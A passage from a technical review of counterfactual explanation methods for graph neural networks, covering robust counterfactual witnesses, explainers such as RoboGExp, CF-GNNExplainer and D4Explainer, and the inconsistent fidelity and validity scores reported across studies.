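The closest real brain graph with the other label was about 1,000 edge changes away on average. Each graph has 116 regions and roughly 670 edges, so even the closest match shared only about a quarter of its edges. Edited graphs were far closer, with a median of 9 changes for one classifier and 134 for the classifier that needed the most.

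The small dataset is part of the reason, since a brain study has only about a hundred candidates and Bail has nearly 19,000. The distance measure is also stricter because it counts every link that differs, whereas KS compares averages.

Brain networks are easier to compare than nodes in a citation network because every brain has the same regions, so the difference between two brains is a definite list of links to add or delete. Abrate and Bonchi's method shortens such a list by undoing changes as long as the label stays different. It starts from a randomly edited graph but could also start from a real match. Two papers in Cora have different neighbours, so making such a list requires first deciding which neighbour of one corresponds to which neighbour of the other.

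*Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2020) gives the main argument for using real graphs. Deleting one edge can split a graph in two, and a model trained only on connected graphs may then change its prediction for reasons unrelated to the original label. The paper's method compares a graph with its ten nearest neighbours of the same label and its ten nearest of another label, and highlights the nodes that distinguish it from those with the other label. On artificial graphs containing either cycles or cliques, the method identified 88% of the relevant edges, compared with 58% for GNNExplainer. The paper leaves node classification to future work.

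### Witnesses that survive changes elsewhere

Counterfactual evidence depends on the neighbourhoods of both the target and its match, so a new link near the match can invalidate it even if nothing changes near the target. An explanation within the target's own neighbourhood is less exposed to changes elsewhere, but it can still fail. In *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for explanations with a guarantee against such failures.

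Let $\ell$ be the target's predicted label. A subgraph $W$ is a counterfactual witness if it is enough on its own for the model to predict $\ell$, and if removing its edges from $G$ changes the label. It is a $k$-robust counterfactual witness if this stays true after any changes to at most $k$ node pairs outside $W$. Changing a pair means deleting its edge if it has one and adding an edge if it does not. For every graph $\tilde{G}$ that can result, three conditions must hold:

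$$f(W, v) = \ell, \qquad f(\tilde{G}, v) = \ell, \qquad f(\tilde{G} \setminus W, v) \neq \ell.$$

A small example shows how an ordinary witness fails. Four nodes form the path $a$–$t$–$b$–$c$, with features 2 for $a$, 0 for $t$, 1 for $b$ and −4 for $c$. Each of the model's two layers takes the mean over a node and its neighbours, and the model labels a node "yes" if the final result is above 0.2. The target is $t$, and the proposed witness is the edge $t$–$a$.

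| Change elsewhere | *t* in the full graph | With only *t*–*a* | Without *t*–*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, yes | 1.00, yes | −0.25, no |
| Delete *b*–*c* | 0.83, yes | 1.00, yes | 0.50, yes |
| Add *a*–*c* | −0.22, no | 1.00, yes | −0.25, no |

In the original graph, $t$–$a$ is both sufficient and necessary for the label. Deleting $b$–$c$, an edge that does not touch the target, leaves the label at "yes" but makes $t$–$a$ unnecessary, because $b$ can support the label alone once $c$ no longer weakens it. Adding $a$–$c$ instead changes the label that the witness was meant to explain.

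If only deletions can happen, the two edges $t$–$a$ and $t$–$b$ together form a 1-robust witness. Removing both leaves $t$ with a score of 0, whether or not $b$–$c$ exists. Robustness therefore costs one extra edge here. If additions are possible too, no witness is robust, since adding $a$–$c$ changes the label whatever $W$ contains. (Qiu and colleagues say that the whole graph is always a trivial robust witness, because nothing remains outside it to change. That is true only for deletions.)

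### How hard it is to check a witness

Checking an ordinary witness takes two runs of the model, one on $W$ alone and one on the graph without $W$. Checking robustness is much harder, because any combination of up to $k$ changes might break the witness.

Qiu and colleagues prove that checking a $k$-robust witness is NP-hard. Their proof uses APPNP, a GNN that scores each node from its own features and then spreads the scores through the graph using personalised PageRank. For APPNP, finding the most damaging changes includes the problem of choosing the $k$ new links that raise a page's PageRank the most, which was already known to be NP-hard.

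According to the same paper, finding a robust witness is co-NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in which a wrong "yes" can be refuted by a short counterexample. The proof is only a sketch, and part of it is doubtful. No witness exists only if every possible subgraph fails, but the proof relies on guessing one subgraph and one set of changes that breaks it, so the problem may be even harder.

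The paper also identifies an easier case, in which the model is an APPNP and at most $b$ changes can involve any one node. A greedy algorithm then finds the most damaging changes in polynomial time. Qiu and colleagues suggest that $b$ is often 5 or less in practice, for example because an atom can form only a few bonds. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) works without a limit per node, but it checks only one of the three conditions, whether a node's label can change.

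The test for the easier case has the same gap. It finds the changes that most favour a rival label, applies them to the full graph and accepts the witness if the target's label stays the same. The proof assumes that removing $W$ will then still change the label, but the four-node example contradicts this. If one deletion is allowed, it can be $t$–$b$, which raises the target's score to 1.00, or $b$–$c$, which raises it to 0.83. The test therefore accepts $t$–$a$, even though deleting $b$–$c$ makes $t$–$a$ unnecessary.

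The example also works for APPNP itself. If the features serve as the nodes' scores and half of each score comes from the neighbourhood at every step, $t$ has a final score of 0.32 with $t$–$a$ and 0.03 without it. Deleting $b$–$c$ changes these scores to 0.46 and 0.25, both above the threshold. With two classes, a second search would close the gap by looking for the changes that most favour the *original* label once $W$ is removed.

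### Generating a witness

RoboGExp, the method that Qiu and colleagues built on these results, produces one witness for a whole set of target nodes. It begins with the targets alone and no edges, and handles one target at a time:

1. Find the node pairs whose change would do most to alter the target's label.
2. Add their edges to the witness, which protects them, because only pairs outside it can change.
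3. Check the enlarged witness, and move on to the next target if it passes.

If a check fails, the method returns the whole graph, which explains nothing. A parallel version divides the graph among several processors. On a Reddit network with 115 million edges, increasing the number of threads from two to ten cut the running time by 71%, close to the 80% that dividing the work perfectly would give.

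The main experiment used a three-layer GCN on CiteSeer, with 20 target papers and $k = 20$. Fidelity+ here is the drop in the share of targets that keep their original label when the explanation is removed (ideally 1), and Fidelity− is the drop when only the explanation is kept (ideally 0). The last column shows how much each method's explanation changed when it was rerun on a perturbed graph, from 0 (identical) to 1.

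| Method | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Size for all 20 targets | Difference after disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGExp | 0.79 | 0.05 | 66 | 0.32 |
| CF² | 0.47 | 0.06 | 132 | 0.68 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.65 | 0.13 | 78 | 0.72 |

RoboGExp did best on every measure and took 59% as long as CF-GNNExplainer. But it was compared with only two methods, both from 2022 and neither designed for robustness. The comparison left out RCExplainer, which is designed for robustness, because no code was available for its node version.

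The results also fall short of the definition. True witnesses would have a fidelity+ of 1, and Qiu and colleagues attribute the 0.79 to some targets having no non-trivial witness. The polynomial-time algorithm does not apply to a GCN, and no program could have checked all of the more than $10^{54}$ ways to delete 20 edges from CiteSeer.

The last column does not test robustness directly either. A robust witness stays valid after the disturbance, so there is no need to compute a new one. The natural test is to keep the old explanation and measure how often it still works on the disturbed graph, but the paper does not report this.

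### Guarantees for whole graphs, and models that change

A similar guarantee exists for graph classification. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) splits a graph's edges into groups, builds a subgraph around each group, and takes a vote across the subgraphs on both the label and the most important edges. Changing $M$ edges affects at most $M$ subgraphs, so a large enough majority cannot be overturned. On artificial graphs where five edges determine the label, the method guaranteed that at least two of the five would stay in the explanation after any edge changes up to a limit that averaged 6.2.

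This guarantee is easier to compute than a robust witness because it is weaker. The label and part of the explanation stay the same, but removing the explanation need not change the label. The guarantee covers the vote among subgraphs, not the original model's prediction, so a user has to use the vote instead.

All these guarantees assume that the model stays fixed. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) studies models that keep learning from a stream of new data, though not on graphs. Initially valid counterfactuals soon stopped working as the model changed, and according to the paper, existing robust methods are not designed for continuous change. Repairing old counterfactuals with small adjustments kept them valid and took less computation than repeatedly generating new ones. A model for a citation network that gains papers every week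 will eventually need retraining, and a witness that remains valid after 20 edges change may not be valid under the new weights.

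## How the explanations are measured, and how the two levels compare

Studies often report different scores for the same explainer. CF-GNNExplainer changed the predicted topic of every Cora paper in one comparison and of about half in another. The scores differ partly because studies use different models and settings, and partly because they use the same name for different calculations.

### Five calculations called fidelity

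Lucic and colleagues define fidelity as the share of nodes whose label did not change, so a low score is good. Villia and colleagues define it as the fall in the probability of the original label, averaged over the targets for which the explainer found a counterfactual. Zhang and colleagues also use the fall in probability, but average it over all targets. For these last two measures, a high score is good.

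De Sanctis and colleagues compare the predictions with the true label $y_i$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(\mathbb{1}[f(G_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[f(G'_i)=y_i],\ 0\right).$$

The printed formula for fidelity counts a case as 1 if the model was right before the edit and wrong after it. It takes a maximum, so every other case counts as 0. The published scores seem to leave out the maximum, so that a wrong prediction corrected by the edit counts as −1. On the MUTAG dataset, CF-GNNExplainer flipped the predictions for 19 of the 188 molecules and had a fidelity of 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.318. Ten correct predictions turning wrong and nine wrong ones turning correct would give these figures, whereas the printed formula would give 0.053 for the same flips.

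An invented example with two explainers, five nodes and two classes shows how much the choice matters. Each number is the probability the model assigns to its original label. If a search fails, the graph stays unchanged.

| Node | Before the edit | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, 0.90 | Flips, 0.30 | Flips, 0.30 |
| 2 | Correct, 0.80 | Flips, 0.40 | Fails |
| 3 | Wrong, 0.60 | Flips, 0.45 | Fails |
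| 4 | Correct, 0.95 | Fails | Fails |
| 5 | Correct, 0.99 | Fails | Fails |

These are the resulting fidelity scores:

| Fidelity | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels unchanged (low is good) | 0.40 | 0.80 | A |
| Correct predictions turned wrong | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| The same, minus wrong predictions corrected | 0.20 | 0.20 | Tie |
| Fall in probability, successes only | 0.38 | 0.60 | B |
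| Fall in probability, all targets | 0.23 | 0.12 | A |

Explainer A matches B on the one node that B flips, and also flips two more. B still scores higher under Villia and colleagues' definition, because that definition leaves failures out of the average and B's one success was large.

### Minimality and motif proximity

Villia and colleagues use two more scores to check whether every edit was necessary and whether the edits were in a sensible place, because validity and explanation size do not show this.

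Minimality is the share of smaller subsets of an explanation's edits that leave the prediction unchanged. Suppose an explanation adds edges $x$ and $y$, but adding $x$ alone would change the prediction. Of the three smaller subsets (the empty set, $x$ alone and $y$ alone), the empty set and $y$ leave the prediction unchanged, so the score is 2/3, or about 0.67. A score of 1 means that no smaller subset of the edits changes the prediction, but a smaller counterfactual made of entirely different edges may still exist.

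The score also depends on whether the full set of edits counts as one of the subsets. If it does, an explanation with a single edit cannot score above 0.5. Villia and colleagues report a score of 1 for single-edit explanations of whole graphs and 0.5 for single-edit explanations of nodes. They seem to have counted subsets differently at the two levels, so their minimality scores for nodes and graphs are not comparable.

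In artificial graphs with a planted motif, motif proximity is the share of edits that touch the motif. The accuracy score of Lucic and colleagues is stricter, since it counts an explanation as accurate only if all its deletions lie inside a motif. An explanation with two deletions inside a house motif and one far from it has a motif proximity of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.

For explanations with one deletion, accuracy and motif proximity are nearly equal. Motif proximity should be slightly higher because it also counts edges that join a ring to the tree, which touch the ring but aren't part of it. CF-GNNExplainer had an accuracy of 94% on Tree-Cycles in the original tests. Villia and colleagues report a motif proximity of only 0.59 there, with exactly one deletion per explanation, and the difference in definitions cannot explain that gap.

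### Explainers that generate whole graphs

Villia and colleagues also tested explainers that generate an edited graph instead of searching for edits one target at a time. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *D4Explainer*, argue, like Faber and colleagues, that deletion can flip a label merely by producing a graph unlike those the model was trained on. Their method learns what the graphs in a dataset normally look like. Each training step works like this:

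1. Add noise to the adjacency matrix by randomly switching pairs of nodes between linked and unlinked.
2. Give the noisy matrix, the original node features and the noise level to a denoising network, which predicts a probability for every possible edge.
3. Sample a graph from these probabilities and run the GNN on it.
4. Adjust the denoising network to lower the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}}$.

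The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$ is low if the network restores the original edges. The other term, averaged over the samples, is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = -\log(1-p_{\text{old}})$, where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the GNN still assigns to the original label. Because the network rebuilds the entire matrix, it can add edges as easily as delete them.

Other generators work only on whole graphs. RSGG-CE trains one network to turn graphs of one class into graphs of another and a second network to tell the results apart from real graphs. GIST adapts style transfer, a technique from computer vision, to move a graph across the model's decision boundary. CLEAR compresses each graph into a vector and decodes a new graph from it.

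Such methods need many training examples. Graph-SST5, a collection of sentences stored as graphs of words, has 8,544 training graphs, while Cora has only one. An explainer could treat each paper's neighbourhood in Cora as a separate small graph, but neighbourhoods overlap and vary greatly in size, and one that looks realistic alone may not fit the rest of the network.

A generator that explains node labels must also keep track of the target node. CLEAR's decoder does not preserve the order of the nodes, so a matching step must pair the generated nodes with the original ones. A matching error matters little when explaining a molecule's label, but a node-level explanation is useless if the target node cannot be identified.

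Running time and memory are another obstacle. According to Chen and colleagues, D4Explainer's memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes and its running time with the cube. At that rate, processing all of Cora at once would take about 1.4 million times as long as processing a molecule with 24 atoms, and an average BA-Shapes neighbourhood, with 304 nodes, would take about 2,000 times as long. Even on the small graphs of Graph-SST5, Villia and colleagues needed 31 hours to train D4Explainer, compared with 14 seconds for RSGG-CE.

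### Node scores beside graph scores

Villia and colleagues ran CF² and D4Explainer at both levels and CF-GNNExplainer on nodes only. This table gives the node-level validity, followed by the average number of edits:

| Graph | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 100%, 1.1 | 69%, 22.9 | 53%, 34.9 |
| Tree-Cycles | 39%, 1.0 | 35%, 4.7 | 100%, 1.3 |
| Cora | 100%, 2.7 | 4%, 1.2 | – |
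| PubMed | 100%, 2.3 | 88%, 6.6 | – |

They do not say why D4Explainer has no results on the two citation networks, but its cost is a likely reason.

The graph-level table has the same format. BA-2Motifs and BA-4Motifs consist of random 25-node graphs, each containing one planted motif that determines its label. BBBP contains molecules.

| Dataset | CF² | D4Explainer | RSGG-CE | GIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
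| BA-2Motifs | 79%, 5.1 | 88%, 36.7 | 96%, 8.5 | 57%, 29.6 |
| BA-4Motifs | 61%, 6.8 | 100%, 5.8 | 100%, 4.3 | 79%, 31.1 |
| BBBP | 22%, 2.1 | 90%, 10.5 | 34%, 4.7 | 38%, 28.0 |
| Graph-SST5 | 6%, 2.2 | 86%, 9.0 | 45%, 8.7 | 80%, 25.7 |

High validity at the graph level often comes with very large edits. GIST changed 28 bonds on average in BBBP molecules that have only about 25, so the counterfactual can hardly resemble the original molecule. On BA-2Motifs, D4Explainer made 37 edits per graph, although an exhaustive search found a one-edit counterfactual for every graph.

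Villia and colleagues conclude that the explainers behave fairly consistently across the two levels but do somewhat worse on nodes. CF²'s average validity, however, was higher on their four node datasets (49%) than on their seven graph datasets (41%). These averages mix easy and hard datasets. The graph dataset BA-2Motifs and the node dataset BA-Shapes are more comparable, because both attach small motifs to the same type of random graph. Validity was lower on BA-Shapes than on BA-2Motifs, at 69% versus 79% for CF² and 53% versus 88% for D4Explainer. CF² also needed more than four times as many edits on BA-Shapes.

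Neighbourhood size explains the large edits on BA-Shapes better than the number of classes, which is the explanation Villia and colleagues give. A three-layer GCN on BA-Shapes uses about 300 nodes for an average target, while a house in BA-2Motifs belongs to a graph of 25 nodes. BA-4Motifs has four classes, as BA-Shapes does, but both methods needed fewer than seven edits there.

They also take CF-GNNExplainer's results as a sign that adapting a method to the task can matter more than allowing it to add edges. That may be true, but the three node-level methods do not seem to have been tested on the same nodes. Tree-Cycles has 88 test nodes, and no whole number out of 88 gives CF-GNNExplainer's validity of 0.387. Twelve out of 31 does, and dividing its total running time by its time per node also gives 31. CF²'s validity of 0.352 is 31 out of 88, so CF² was probably tested on all the test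 nodes and CF-GNNExplainer on about a third of them.

Their fidelity scores on Tree-Cycles suggest a mismatch too. When CF-GNNExplainer succeeded, it lowered the probability of the original label by 0.984 on average, so the model must have been at least that confident about those nodes. D4Explainer flipped every node, with an average fall of only 0.198. In a two-class problem, a flip means the probability has dropped to 0.5 or less. If both scores described the same model and nodes, the model would have to be about 98% confident about 39% of the nodes and no more than 52% confident, on average, about the rest. It is much more likely that the scores come from different samples or different models.

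### Why results for the same method differ

CF-GNNExplainer appears in more node-level comparisons than any other method, which makes it the best test of how far results agree. These are the shares of labels it changed:

| Tests by | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucic and colleagues | 61% | 79% | – |
| Tan and colleagues | 75% | 100% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64% | 49% | 49% |
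| Villia and colleagues | 100% | 39% | 100% |

Even the ranking of the datasets by difficulty changes between sets of tests. Tree-Cycles was easier than BA-Shapes in the first two and harder in the other two.

The learning rate may explain much of the low score on Tree-Cycles. An edge's mask entry starts at 1 and must fall below 0 within 500 rounds. Lucic and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.1, so the gradient has to average more than 0.02 per round. Villia and colleagues used 0.01, which raises the required average to 0.2. Lucic and colleagues also tried 0.01 and found that 0.1 produced more counterfactuals.

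Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, could explain why results on BA-Shapes did not get worse in the same way. Lucic and colleagues used a momentum of 0.9 on BA-Shapes, which can make steps up to ten times longer, and none on Tree-Cycles. If Villia and colleagues kept those settings, the lower learning rate would have worsened results most on Tree-Cycles. But this would not explain why validity on BA-Shapes rose to 100%.

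A brute-force check would show whether the failures on Tree-Cycles came from the search. An average neighbourhood there has 19 edges, so testing the deletion of each edge and each pair of edges takes 190 runs of the model, fewer than the 500 that CF-GNNExplainer uses. Villia and colleagues left out their exhaustive baseline for nodes because edits near a target are so likely to change its label. That is a good reason to include the baseline, which would show how easy each dataset is.

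The limit of five edits that Zhang and colleagues imposed in their main comparison does not seem enough to explain the 49% validity on Cora. In the tests of Villia and colleagues, CF-GNNExplainer needed only 2.73 deletions on average. Since every explanation has at least one deletion, at most 35% of them can have had six or more, so a limit of five would have left validity at 65% or higher.

ATEX-CF changed 42% of labels when it could make up to 20 deletions and no additions. By the same reasoning, at most 9% of the explanations in the other study can have needed more than 20 deletions, so the limit explains even less of the gap to ATEX-CF.

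The choice of papers matters, but the mix of correctly classified and misclassified papers is not enough to explain the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' separate deletion test, the misclassified papers were the easier group and reached only 35%, so no mix of the two groups could reach 49% or 100%.

That leaves the models as a likely cause. Villia and colleagues do not describe their model, but the average fall in probability of only 0.137 on Cora suggests that many of its predictions had low confidence. If a model assigns 30% to one topic and 25% to another, removing one citation may be enough to swap them. Villia and colleagues also trained on 1,647 papers, compared with 140 in Kipf and Welling's original setup, and a different training set alone can change which papers lie close to a decision boundary.

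Sometimes the baseline seems to have failed. D4Explainer flipped 90% of the BBBP molecules in Villia and colleagues' tests but only 21% in De Sanctis and colleagues' tests. The latter's sparsity scores (edits divided by nodes plus edges) suggest why. An average graph in their image dataset, MSRC, has 77.52 nodes and 198.32 edges, so deleting every edge would give a score of 0.719. CF² scored 0.719 on MSRC and D4Explainer 0.721. The BBBP scores fit the same pattern, so both baselines seem to have mostly learned to delete every edge. Much of XPlore's lead over them would then come from their poor tuning.

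Similar scores can hide such a problem. CF² flipped the prediction for 25% of BBBP molecules in one paper and 22% in the other, but it deleted about 25 bonds per molecule in the first and about two in the second.

### Planted motifs as the right answer

Scores based on motifs assume that the model relies on the motif. Faber and colleagues described five problems with this kind of test in 2021, which Zhang and colleagues summarise. For example, the model may use other evidence, several explanations may be equally correct, and a weak model makes any comparison with the planted motif unreliable. Zhang and colleagues avoid these problems by not scoring ATEX-CF against motifs.

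One difficulty specific to counterfactuals is that several can be equally good. A ring in Tree-Cycles, for example, has six edges, and deleting any one of them breaks it. Motif proximity avoids this problem because it depends only on where the edit is. But a counterfactual for a node outside the rings has to build a ring, and the dataset contains no planted answer for that. Such nodes make up 59% of the Tree-Cycles graph, and Lucic and colleagues and Villia and colleagues both leave them out of their motif scores.

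A low motif score may also be caused by the model. The two motifs in BA-2Motifs, a five-node ring and a house, differ by one edge, so every graph has a correct counterfactual with a single edit inside the motif. The exhaustive search of Villia and colleagues found one-edit counterfactuals for all the graphs, but its motif proximity was only 0.6. In about 40% of cases, then, the edit changed the model's prediction without touching the motif, and almost certainly left the true label unchanged.

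These edits do little to explain what distinguishes a ring from a house, but they changed the prediction, so they reveal a real weakness in the model. Under a motif score, they count as explainer errors. Running several explainers on one fixed model would help separate model weaknesses from explainer errors, because an edit far from the motif that flips the label is evidence about the model, whichever method found it.

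### The missing score for side effects

None of the scores in these comparisons counts changes to the labels of other nodes. Villia and colleagues apply the same measures to graphs and nodes, and a measure designed for separate molecules does not need such a count. Two explainers can therefore score the same even if only one of them also changes the labels of neighbours.

The omission matters most when an explanation makes many edits. D4Explainer made 35 edits per target on BA-Shapes. Deleting one edge in that graph can affect hundreds of its 700 nodes in a three-layer GCN, so each explanation may have changed many other predictions, but the published figures don't include how many.

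A simple addition would be the share of targets whose counterfactual changes no other label:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(G'_i,v_i)\neq f(G,v_i)\ \text{ and }\ f(G'_i,u)=f(G,u)\ \text{ for all } u\neq v_i\right].$$

The share of targets that the explainer flips without also flipping other nodes cannot exceed ordinary validity. The difference between the two is the share of targets that it flips only together with other nodes.
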